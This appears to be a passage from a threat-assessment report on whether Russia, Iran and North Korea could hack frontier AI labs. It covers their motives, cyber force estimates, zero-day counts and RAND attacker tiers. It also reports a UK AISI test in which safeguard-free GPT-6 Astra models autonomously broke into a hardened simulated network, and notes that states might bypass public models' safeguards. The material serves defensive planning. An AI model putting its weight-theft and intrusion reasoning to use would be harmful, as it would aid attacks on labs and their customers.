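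Neither case involved AI, but data centres also depend on cooling, and many use a lot of water. If hackers turned off the cooling, the chips would normally shut down before they overheated, so the likely result would be an outage with little permanent damage. A frontier lab's suppliers should also be better at protecting their control systems than a supermarket or a small town.

### Espionage for the armed forces and the secret police

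Iran also hacks to obtain military technology and to spy on its opponents. The best public evidence that it hacks for military technology comes from US criminal charges, which remain allegations because the accused are out of reach of US courts.

In 2018 the US Justice Department charged nine men connected to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company, with stealing more than 31 terabytes of research and other data, much of it for the Guard. That is over fifteen times the size of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier. But the hackers allegedly took it over several years from hundreds of universities, using professors' stolen passwords, which is a different task from copying a single huge file from a closely watched server. In 2020 the department charged three more men, one of them allegedly a Guard member, over a campaign against aerospace and satellite companies.

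An AI lab would interest the same people for its information about the American military. Kahn cites news reports that US forces used Claude to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Iranian commanders would want to know what information the model received and what mistakes it made. The most sensitive material is probably on government networks, but a lab might hold contracts, test results or messages about problems that military users reported.

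The clearest case of Iranian surveillance is Rana, a front company for Iran's intelligence ministry. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2020 and said the ministry had used it to hack and monitor dissidents and journalists, among others. An exiled journalist's conversations with a chatbot might reveal sources, travel plans or unpublished work.

Hackers could read them without breaking into a lab, by tricking the journalist into giving up a password. Mint Sandstorm has gotten into many people's email accounts this way. Such an attack would compromise one customer's account but give Iran no access to the lab's weights or recipes.

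### Leaks meant to embarrass

Iranian hackers have also published stolen files to hurt the victims. In July 2022 they wiped computers belonging to the Albanian government, which shelters an Iranian opposition group, and later leaked documents. American investigators found that the hackers had entered the network about 14 months before the attack. Iran denied involvement, and Albania broke off diplomatic relations.

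American prosecutors say that hackers working for the Guard stole documents from Donald Trump's presidential campaign in 2024 and offered them to journalists. Most news organisations declined to publish the files, so the operation embarrassed the campaign much less than Russia's 2016 leaks had embarrassed the Democrats. The following summer, after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, hackers using the name "Robert" told Reuters that they might release more emails. Iran, or people acting for it, can therefore keep stolen files and use them later as a threat.

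A lab's internal messages about its military work would be obvious material for such a leak. If employees had objected to their model being used against Iran, or had warned that it made mistakes, publishing their messages could embarrass both the company and the US government. The hackers would only need access to email or chat.

### The case that Iran has no use for frontier weights

None of these cases involved a frontier lab, and Iran has little reason to put much effort into stealing a model, because it has no AI company that could build on one and it can download free alternatives. Identifying protesters in camera footage or tracking their phones depends more on specialised software and access to data than on a frontier chatbot.

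Much of Iran's disruptive hacking doesn't need advanced AI either. In late 2023 hackers linked to the Revolutionary Guard got into control devices at American water facilities. Many of the devices still had their factory password, so advanced AI would have added almost nothing. It could help hackers attack well-defended targets, though, such as a data centre's control systems.

Iran could probably obtain the two servers needed to run a stolen model, even under a blockade. Using the model for anything important would be risky, because if American or Israeli intelligence found the servers, aircraft could destroy them. Copies of a free model are much easier to replace than a stolen one.

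These objections would be weaker if Iran wanted to publish the weights rather than use them, which would serve Rezaei's stated aim of hurting American investors. But Iran would still have to get the weights out of the lab, and stealing embarrassing emails or threatening a building in Abu Dhabi is far easier.

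## How sanctions, strikes and wars change the choice of targets

Sanctions or war can quickly change a state's reasons for attacking an AI lab. They can make attacks on foreign technology firms more likely by creating shortages, which lead the state to steal what it can no longer buy, and by removing its fear of retaliation, since a government already under sanctions or bombardment has less to lose. They can also make attacks less likely, at least for a time, by diverting hackers to the war, or by killing the people and destroying the offices and internet connections they depend on.

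Comparing attacks before and after a shock can help separate these effects, but the counts are unreliable. In wartime, governments tell companies to search their networks, security firms publish more, and hackers claim attacks that may not have happened. Reported attacks can therefore rise even if real ones don't.

### Russia after February 2022

Russian phishing rose by 250% against Ukraine and by more than 300% against NATO countries between 2020 and 2022, according to figures from Google's security firm Mandiant in Breaking Defense (2023). Using one company's figures for both years makes the comparison better than most, though Mandiant's analysts may have looked harder for Russian activity once the war began.

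The invasion can't explain all of the increase. Phishing had already jumped in the spring and autumn of 2021, when Russia was preparing to attack, so a comparison of 2022 with 2021 would probably show a smaller rise. The toughest sanctions came after the invasion, so they can't explain the 2021 jump.

There is good evidence that the war diverted Russian hackers to Ukraine. Google describes several Russian groups shifting their focus there and a dramatic increase in destructive attacks on the country. Attacks on critical infrastructure outside Ukraine did not surge to match. Sanctions had already hurt Russia badly, but it could have lost far more in a war with NATO, so it still had reason to hold back from such attacks.

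Russia also lost legal access to advanced chips and much Western software, and its digital minister estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022. Hacking can't make up for most of these losses, and Russia has relied mainly on smugglers for chips. Hackers can steal designs and know-how, but there is little public evidence that sanctions have made Russian hackers do this more often. One relevant case involved an employee rather than a hacking group. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing on information from the chip companies ASML and NXP, where he had worked.

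### North Korea's move from banks to cryptocurrency

Shortage explains more of North Korea's behaviour, because the country was short of money, which hackers can steal over a network. In 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council banned most of its legal exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles. Its hackers were robbing banks at the time, and in February 2016 they stole $81 million by sending fraudulent transfer orders from Bangladesh's central bank. The next year they began attacking South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges. By the American estimate that Gabbard gave, North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, nearly 25 times what it took from Bangladesh.

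The timing doesn't prove that sanctions caused the move. North Korea was already stealing for money, since the Bangladesh theft came about a month before the first new sanctions. After that theft, banks tightened their checks on transfers, and during 2017 Bitcoin's price rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000, which made exchanges much richer targets. Sanctions probably increased the regime's need for stolen money, but prices and weak security led its hackers to cryptocurrency in particular.

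Better reporting explains part of the increase, because anyone can see a large cryptocurrency theft on the public ledger, whereas a bank may keep a loss quiet. But few banks could hide a loss the size of Bybit's, so most of the increase is probably real.

### Iran in the June 2025 war

Nozomi Networks' *Threat Actor Activity Related to the Iran Conflict* (2025) provides one of the few counts of Iranian attacks. The firm, which protects industrial equipment, recorded 28 attacks by Iranian groups in May and June 2025, up from 12 in March and April. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the attacks were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The attacks probably weren't independent, though, since one group can hit several companies in a single campaign.

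The dates are a bigger problem, because 43 of the 61 days in the later period came before Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. Nozomi gives no daily breakdown, so some or even most of the 28 attacks may have come before the first strike. The victims were mainly American transport and manufacturing companies, but this may only reflect who buys Nozomi's products.

Another security firm, Radware, estimated that Iranian cyberattacks on Israeli targets had risen by 700% within days, according to Axios' *U.S. companies brace for Israel-Iran cyber spillover* (2025). Without a starting number, the percentage doesn't show how many attacks there were. Iran also used AI to spread fake news and to pose as demoralised Israelis on social media. These campaigns involved misuse of AI tools rather than intrusion, and the Middle East Institute found that they seemed to reach few people.

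### Iran since February 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is the best test of how destruction affects a hacking force. *Successful War Leaves Iran With One Option, Cyber* (Uren, 2026) reports that strikes hit the Revolutionary Guard's cyberwarfare headquarters and killed a deputy minister at the intelligence ministry, which controls several hacking groups. Iran's internet was almost completely shut down for 47 days. For most of that time, Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, could see only about 20,000 Iranian online services a day, compared with roughly 3 million at February's peak.

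At first Iran's hackers did very little. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) said on 2 March that they had failed to play a meaningful role. SecurityWeek reported that CrowdStrike had seen no large state campaign by then, but had seen a surge of attacks by sympathisers. Unit 42 cites an estimate of 60 active groups, some of them pro-Russian. Much of the evidence for what these groups did is their own claims on Telegram.

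Unit 42 thinks Iran's state hackers were held up for only hours to days before they moved to satellite connections such as Starlink. In March Handala, a group controlled by the intelligence ministry, wiped data from computers at Stryker, a medical-equipment maker in Michigan. Axios (2026) reported that the company's online ordering system was still down nearly a week later.

*Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that Iranian cyberattacks attract a lot of attention but do little to change a war. It also suggests that Iran could do less because the same hackers had to keep up their existing spying while looking for ways into new targets.

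Iranian hackers were already targeting American water and energy systems before the war. From November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into at least 75 industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with other American agencies, says that Iranian campaigns against critical infrastructure have escalated, probably in response to the fighting. But of the eight internet addresses it listed in April, the hackers had been using seven since January 2025, before either war.

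The hackers also improved their methods between February 2025 and August 2026, going from attacking one manufacturer's controllers to attacking several, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026).

The war therefore didn't lead Iran to this kind of target, but it may have changed what the hackers did there. In 2023 they mostly left political messages on screens, whereas in 2026 they disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning its operators. One would expect this from a government that feared retaliation less, although the hackers' growing skill could also explain it.

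Uren predicted in March that the danger would grow as the war faded from the headlines. Hacking teams are much cheaper to rebuild than missile factories and harder to destroy from the air, and their attacks are less likely to provoke bombing. The October attack on French supermarkets, which France blames on the Guard, fits this prediction. A Wall Street Journal passage in Political Wire's *Iran’s New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026) also describes Iran as hitting a wider range of targets and doing more physical harm.

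### Technology, customers or nationality

In the cases below, hackers who attacked a technology firm were more often trying to reach its customers or punish its country than interested in its technology.

| Target | Attacker | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat, an American satellite company, in February 2022 | Russia | Customers: Ukraine's armed forces used its network |
| Western logistics and technology firms, since 2022 | Russia | Customers: they helped to deliver aid to Ukraine |
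| Safe{Wallet}, in 2025 | North Korea | Customers: Bybit used its software |
| Unitronics controllers at American water plants, in 2023 | Iran | Nationality: the manufacturer is Israeli |
| Stryker, in March 2026 | Iran | Nationality: Handala cited the American bombing of a girls' school |
| A Californian defence company involved in AI | North Korea | Technology, probably for military use |

American agencies also warned in June 2025 that firms with ties to Israeli research and defence companies were in particular danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Iran-Tied Hackers Pose Ongoing Risk to American Firms* (2025). Weak security matters too, since many of the controllers Iran attacked were directly reachable from the internet. Frontier labs should be harder to break into, but most are American, some have military customers, and their technology is valuable, so they could attract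 hackers for any of the reasons in the table.

### Military use of a lab's models

A lab's military contract gives a hostile state a reason to attack it, even if that state has no use for the lab's models. Early in March 2026 an Iranian news agency listed six American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Palantir, as targets because of their links to American and Israeli military operations, according to Gizmodo. Iran's Revolutionary Guards followed with a list of 18 firms on 31 March, according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026).

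The Guard's stated reason was that American technology and AI companies were the main element in "designing and tracking terror targets", according to Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East*. The longer list included Google and Meta, which train large AI models, but also Apple, Tesla and HP. Apple and Tesla are not known mainly for military work, so being American and well known probably counted too.

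A lab's military role can also change quickly. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Claude became part of Maven, a US military targeting system, in late 2024. The US government later barred Anthropic from serving the military because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI was among the companies that took over its role, which gives Iran more reason to target OpenAI. Anthropic may not be much safer, since Iran could still blame it for earlier strikes and want its records from that time.

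Iran acted on this reasoning when it struck Amazon's data centres. But the strikes and the published lists do not show that hackers choose labs for their defence contracts. The nearest evidence on hacking comes from other defence suppliers. Page (2026) describes Google's finding that companies developing new defence technology are drawing more attention from state-backed spies. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* notes that Russia, Iran and North Korea all appear in Google's analysis, along with China. A lab with a Pentagon contract resembles these companies in some ways, but hackers would have so many other reasons to attack it that outsiders could rarely tell whether the contract had mattered.

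### Tighter chip controls and a resumed war

Tighter chip controls would mainly make stolen recipes more valuable to Russia. Suppose a Russian developer has 5,000 chips and loses half of them to new controls. A recipe that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 2.8, roughly a year's progress on the historical trend, would let the remaining 2,500 chips do the work of 7,000. Stolen weights would gain less value, because Russia could still get the two servers needed to run them. Iran and North Korea have few AI chips to lose, so tighter controls would change their incentives less.

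If the war with Iran resumed, the danger to Gulf data centres would rise immediately, while the danger from hacking might fall for a few days. Bombing and shutdowns could interrupt Iran's hackers again, but the hackers would keep any access they already had. Axios reports that Iranian hackers often prepare attacks months or even years before a crisis. Iran could therefore break into a lab or one of its suppliers in peacetime and use that access once its hackers were back online.

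Russia might become more dangerous to the labs after the war in Ukraine ends. If the fighting stopped but the chip controls remained, Russia would still be short of computing power, and its best hackers would have more time to look for ways around the shortage.

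## Estimating the size and skill of the three cyber forces

A state may have good reasons to attack an AI lab but lack hackers skilled enough to get in. Outsiders judge a state's capability by counting its hackers, estimating its spending, ranking it on an index, or studying its known attacks. The results differ on which of the three states is strongest. North Korea has the largest published headcount, Russia ranks highest on the indexes, and the zero-day counts change from year to year.

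### Counting hackers

South Korea has published estimates of the size of North Korea's cyber force for more than a decade. The 2013 and 2015 figures come from DW's *North Korea cyber army 'double the size imagined'* (2015), and the 2014 figure comes from SecurityWeek. Kim's *Number of N. Korean hackers rises to 7,700* (2017) gives the 2017 figure, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024) gives the latest.

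| Date | Total | Core hackers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,000 | Not given | South Korea's defence minister |
| July 2014 | 5,900 | 1,200 | An unnamed military source |
| January 2015 | 6,000 | Not given | A defence ministry white paper |
| March 2017 | 7,700 | 1,700 | Korea Institute for National Unification, in Seoul |
| October 2024 | 8,400 | Not given | South Korea's Cyber Operations Command |

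The force supposedly doubled in about two years and then grew by only 40% over the next ten. Part of the early jump may reflect better intelligence or a broader definition of who counts, since training 3,000 hackers in two years would be difficult for any country.

About a fifth of the people in the 2014 and 2017 totals were core hackers. The rest apparently worked in supporting roles, which could include translation, running servers or sorting stolen files. If the proportion hasn't changed, the 8,400 people counted in 2024 include roughly 1,700–1,900 core hackers. Other estimates range from 1,800 people in 2017 to 7,000 in 2019, according to Recorded Future (2023), and much of the disagreement could come from whether they count support staff.

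North Korea's training system is consistent with a small core. Recorded Future describes reports that the regime sends the top 100 computer science students from its elite programmes to a military university, and then sends the best university students to China and Russia. If 100 students enter each year, the system would train 1,000 people in ten years.

It is unclear whether any of these totals include North Korea's thousands of remote IT workers. If they do, they overstate the number of people who break into networks.

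The number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of attackers. South Korea's military recorded 19,000 attempted attacks in 2025, according to *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025* (IntelliNews, 2026). But 18,792 of them were attempts to get administrator access to websites, and one person with a script can make thousands of these. The Cyber Operations Command also said it had trouble identifying who was responsible.

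No comparable series exists for Russia. In 2017 the Russian security company Zecurion estimated that the country had about 1,000 state hackers, but that figure is now very old. American indictments provide only a minimum, because they name only people whom investigators could identify. One indictment in 2018 charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party. Any count of Russian state hackers may also leave out criminals like Belan, who worked for the FSB in the Yahoo case.

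Estimates for Iran vary even more with the definition. James Lewis of CSIS wrote in *Iran and Cyber Power* (2019) that leaders of the Basij, a militia under the Revolutionary Guard, claimed to have 120,000 cyberwar volunteers, a number he thought was probably exaggerated. Most such volunteers would be more useful for posting propaganda than for breaking into a technology company. Iran's more capable hackers often work for front companies like Rana, whose staff lists are secret. No published number for Iran is good enough to compare with the South Korean estimates.

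### The 175,000 Chinese hackers

The largest headcount in the literature on AI security is for China. RAND says that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in April 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Wray didn't give that number. He told a congressional subcommittee that if all of the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. A total of 175,000 requires 3,500 FBI staff:

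50 × 3,500 = 175,000.

Wray didn't say how many staff he was counting. If he meant only 1,000, his 50-to-1 ratio would give 50,000 hackers. He also didn't say whether "Chinese hackers" included contractors, criminals or support staff. He was speaking at a hearing on the FBI's budget, so he had an incentive to choose a striking comparison. Zecurion's 2017 estimate for China was 20,000, so published figures differ almost ninefold.

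If China had 175,000 hackers, it would have about 21 times as many as North Korea has cyber staff. China's force is surely much larger, but this ratio compares a broad, undefined group with the cyber staff counted in a South Korean military estimate.

### Tracing North Korea's budget

RAND also reports that North Korea allegedly spends 10–20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or around $400–800 million. It cites a 2015 BBC article, *North Korean hackers 'could kill', warns key defector*. The percentages are an estimate by that defector, Kim Heung-kwang, who taught computer science in North Korea for 20 years before he escaped in 2004. He said he was still in regular contact with well-placed people inside the country.

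Both ends of RAND's range imply a military budget of $4 billion, which must come from another source because the BBC article gives no dollar figure. North Korea publishes defence spending only as a share of the state budget, so the $4 billion is also an estimate.

Kim also put the force at about 6,000 people, the same figure as in the South Korean white paper four months earlier, so the two estimates may not be independent. Spread over 6,000 people, the budget would be roughly $67,000–133,000 per person per year. That seems high for such a poor country, even allowing for equipment and the cost of living abroad. Kim made other claims that call for caution, including that North Korea had prepared an attack designed to destroy a city. Another specialist told the BBC that such threats were theoretical.

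The estimate is therefore a guess made 11 years ago by someone who had left the country 11 years earlier. It may be about right, but it can't support a comparison with other states.

Even an accurate budget would be an incomplete measure of a state's cyber capability. RAND notes that states can reuse tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them much less than building the capability did. A state that invested heavily ten years ago may be stronger than its current spending suggests. A dollar also buys far more of a programmer's time in Pyongyang than in Washington.

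North Korea also earns money from hacking. The roughly $3.4 billion not recovered from the Binance theft would cover four to eight years of the budget RAND estimates. The regime has other uses for the money, but it is unlikely to be short of funds for successful hackers.

Zecurion put Russia's cyber spending at about $300 million a year in 2017. RAND cites an American defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. These figures probably cover different things, since the American one is for the whole defence department. Russia can also get criminals to do some hacking at little or no cost. There is no reliable public total for Iran, partly because its contractors' work may appear under other headings or not at all.

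### The 2021 and 2022 rankings

In *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, assessed 15 countries in seven categories, including strategy, intelligence gathering, defence and offensive capability. Its analysts judged each country qualitatively and placed it in one of three tiers. The United States was alone in the first tier, Russia and China were in the second, and Iran and North Korea were in the third.

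The third tier also included Japan and Indonesia, neither of which is known for breaking into foreign companies. The IISS measured national power broadly, so a weak digital economy or poor defences counted against a country. Such weaknesses matter in a long conflict, but they don't make North Korean hackers less dangerous to an AI lab.

Harvard's *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, from the Belfer Center, scored 30 countries on eight goals, such as surveillance, defence, intelligence and making money. For each goal it multiplied a score for capability by a score for intent, then averaged the results. Russia came third, behind the United States and China. Iran came tenth and North Korea fourteenth.

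Averaging the eight goal scores favours countries that do a bit of everything. A country that scored 100 on two goals and zero on the other six would average 25, below a country that scored 40 on all eight. North Korea came first for making money by hacking, but ranked behind countries overall that have never stolen money this way. For a lab's security team, the scores on individual goals are more useful than the overall ranking.

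Both rankings are out of date, since they appeared before ChatGPT and before the thefts from Bybit and Binance. The IISS published a second volume in 2023, but it covered ten other countries. The *World Cybercrime Index* (2024), from researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, covers profit-driven criminals rather than intelligence services. It ranks Russia first and North Korea seventh as sources of such crime, based on a 2021 survey of 92 experts. No direct successor to the IISS or Belfer rankings seems to cover all three states.

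### Zero-days

Finding a zero-day in well-tested software takes skill, and buying one takes money and contacts, so zero-days are a better measure of ability than headcounts. Google counts the zero-days that attackers used before a fix was available and attributes some of them to states. The 2024 figures below are from CPO Magazine, and most of the 2025 figures are from Google's latest annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

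| State | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korea | 5 | 0 |
| Russia | 3 | Probably no more than 3 |
| Iran | None listed | No separate figure |

The Russian figure for 2025 is an inference. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google linked 15 zero-days to state espionage groups in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries. Subtracting China's ten leaves five for all the other countries. If the UAE and at least one other country used one each, Russia used at most three.

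In 2024, Google attributed as many zero-days to North Korea as to China, which has a much larger force. This is good evidence that North Korea has some very capable hackers. Google attributed none to it in 2025, but its hackers were still dangerous, since they carried out the Bybit theft that year. They probably got in by fooling an employee, and hackers who can do that have little reason to use up a zero-day.

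China's lead is more stable. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* attributed seven zero-days to Chinese groups in 2022 and 12 in 2023. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that China can draw on industry, academia and government to develop zero-days. Russia, Iran and North Korea have nothing similar on that scale.

The counts cover only zero-days that somebody discovered and disclosed. Google attributed 42 of the 90 it tracked in 2025, so any actor could have used the other 48. Charrier and colleagues also think that attackers have become better at hiding. The counts therefore understate the strength of a state that rarely gets caught.

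Commercial spyware makers and their customers accounted for 18 of the 42 zero-days, more than all state espionage groups combined. A government can rent this ability, so a count of the zero-days its own hackers use may not reflect what it could do. Sanctions make it harder for the three states to buy from the better-known vendors, but Russia has skilled criminals at home. Charrier and colleagues found that a gang overlapping with Evil Corp used a zero-day to break into victims' systems in July 2025, the first time they had seen it do so. Another Russian group, which mixes crime with espionage, had used two in 2024. Google counts financially motivated groups separately from state spies, so Russia's total of three for 2024 may understate what its intelligence services could obtain.

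### Staying hidden and reaching hard targets

Russia has the strongest record of getting into well-defended networks undetected. The SVR entered the American software company SolarWinds by September 2019 and hid malicious code in its updates. Thousands of customers, including the US Treasury, installed them. Nobody exposed the operation until December 2020, about 15 months after the SVR got in.

Iranian hackers spent nearly as long, about 14 months, in the Albanian government's network. But that was a much easier target, so the similar duration doesn't indicate similar skill. Many of Iran's other successes have depended on weak security, such as default passwords on water controllers.

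North Korea's TraderTraitor hackers robbed Bybit less than three weeks after compromising the Safe{Wallet} developer's computer. They didn't need to stay hidden for longer, because Bybit was bound to notice a theft of that size. They still reached a wallet that Bybit normally kept offline, which is a hard target by commercial standards. Someone stealing model weights would need some ability to get past strong defences, as TraderTraitor did, and then to stay unnoticed while copying a very large file, as the SVR might.

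Publicly known cases are a biased sample. RAND reports that many national security experts said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It also says that most advanced hacking groups persist for years before discovery, but the study it cites for this is about how long zero-days last, not how long intruders stay in a network.

On the public evidence, Russia is the most capable of the three at quiet espionage. North Korea is nearly as good at the narrower skill of breaking into companies that hold money, and Iran is clearly behind both. This ranking is more useful than one by headcount, which would put North Korea far ahead of Russia.

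### The December 2026 test

All of these estimates assume that hacking depends on skilled people. That assumption became much weaker on 1 December 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

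The network, Zero Energy, represented a company doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its domains. They had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's main administrator account, which would give them control of that domain's Windows computers.

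AISI deliberately built weaknesses into its earlier networks, but not into this one. The models formed hypotheses about how the services worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

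AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on it took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). As recently as April, the best result was from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI found could complete a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

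The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Zorz also reports that a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

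A real attacker might have some advantages the models lacked, such as skilled human guidance or a larger budget. Many real networks are also easier targets. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during safety tests in the summer, models from four companies got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Other tests suggest that the best humans still had an edge a few months earlier. In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams using AI were faster in a set of hacking challenges, but the top human team solved more of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "elite" ones. Neither test included GPT-6.2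 Astra.

### What cheap skill does for a small force

A run costs $168, so money is no obstacle. RAND's lower estimate of North Korea's cyber budget is $400 million, and a thousandth of that would pay for about 2,400 runs. The limits are now access to the model, the people needed for the rest of the work, and the defenders.

Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of human work and AI can do 60 of them. Each hacker can then carry out 2.5 times as many intrusions, because each one takes only 40 hours. A core of 1,800 North Korean hackers could do the work of 4,500. If AI can do 90 of the 100 hours, each hacker can carry out ten times as many. The remaining hours would go to choosing targets, recruiting insiders, handling mistakes and deciding what to do with the results.

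China's hackers can use AI too, so the same multiplier would leave their numerical advantage unchanged. But a small force gains more if AI gives it a skill it lacked. Iran probably has the most to gain of the three, since its hackers have often relied on careless victims. Russia's best teams can already do much of what GPT-6.2 Astra did, so AI mostly saves them time.

AI could also help with the work of support staff, who seem to make up about four-fifths of North Korea's force. A model can translate and summarise stolen documents in minutes, which would let a small agency use far more material, including any messages and code it took from an AI lab.

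Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but thinks it is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If so, AI increases the threat mainly by making these groups more capable.

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reports that by early November experts had not yet seen a surge in attacks to match the flood of newly discovered flaws. Software makers were using AI to fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, which also eliminates zero-days that states had been saving. This protects organisations that install the updates quickly, as frontier labs presumably do.

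The AISI result is more worrying for a lab's recipes, email and customer data than for its weights. The models only had to obtain one short piece of text, and nobody was watching. A weight thief would have to move terabytes past a security team that is looking for that. AISI hasn't shown whether a model can do this.

The three states also can't buy the model as AISI tested it, because the public version has safeguards. They would have to bypass those safeguards, steal the model or wait for an open-weight equivalent. Testers were already assessing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one of similar ability would appear around March or April 2027. The wait could be longer, since AISI warned after studying the gap that past results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps.

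## Where the three states fall in attacker tiers and developers' security frameworks

Labs and the people who write security standards for them usually describe attackers by skill and resources rather than by country. Anthropic, for example, uses security levels from RAND, which sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused RAND's definitions unchanged in 2026.

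| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What else the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing prepared in advance |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
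| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades |

Each class describes an operation, so one country can run operations in several classes at once. An operation belongs in a class if it is about as powerful as one with the listed people and money, whatever it actually cost. Ten hackers whose AI tools let them do the work of 100 would count as OC4, even if they spent far less than $10 million. The top two budgets are so far apart that a $50 million operation, which is too big for OC4, belongs in OC5 with operations twenty times its size.

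RAND then defined a security level to match each class. A company at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attacks, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 attacks. RAND was more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of the experts it consulted thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

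These levels originally applied only to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set for recipes, and accept that a lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its recipes at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That would leave the recipes vulnerable to a North Korean contractor, because insiders belong to OC3 and level 2 isn't designed to stop them.

### How experts scored the attacks

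To decide what each security level should include, RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds model weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. It interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier labs, about how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND showed them provisional scores, collected their objections and held workshops. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than an average. If a method scored above 1 for a class, RAND generally put protection against it in the matching security level.

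Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that expected only criminals could ignore those eight methods. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the scores are least certain for operations like those of Russia's intelligence services.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security, roughly SL1. A frontier lab should be harder to attack, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against one. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker any closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

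Each score already includes the attacker's willingness to use the method, given the costs and risks. A low score for an armed break-in, for example, might reflect a government's reluctance to send soldiers into a foreign data centre rather than a lack of soldiers. Lowering that score again because the government is cautious would count the same caution twice. But the experts were judging attackers who were already trying to steal weights, so the scores don't measure whether Iran wants them. Willingness can also change, since a government under bombardment may accept risks that it would have avoided in 2024.

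A score covers a single operation, but a state can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although they have many targets besides AI labs.

### Placing Russia, Iran and North Korea

RAND's definitions don't assign countries to classes. OC4 covers many of the leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies, a category broad enough to include all three states. OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

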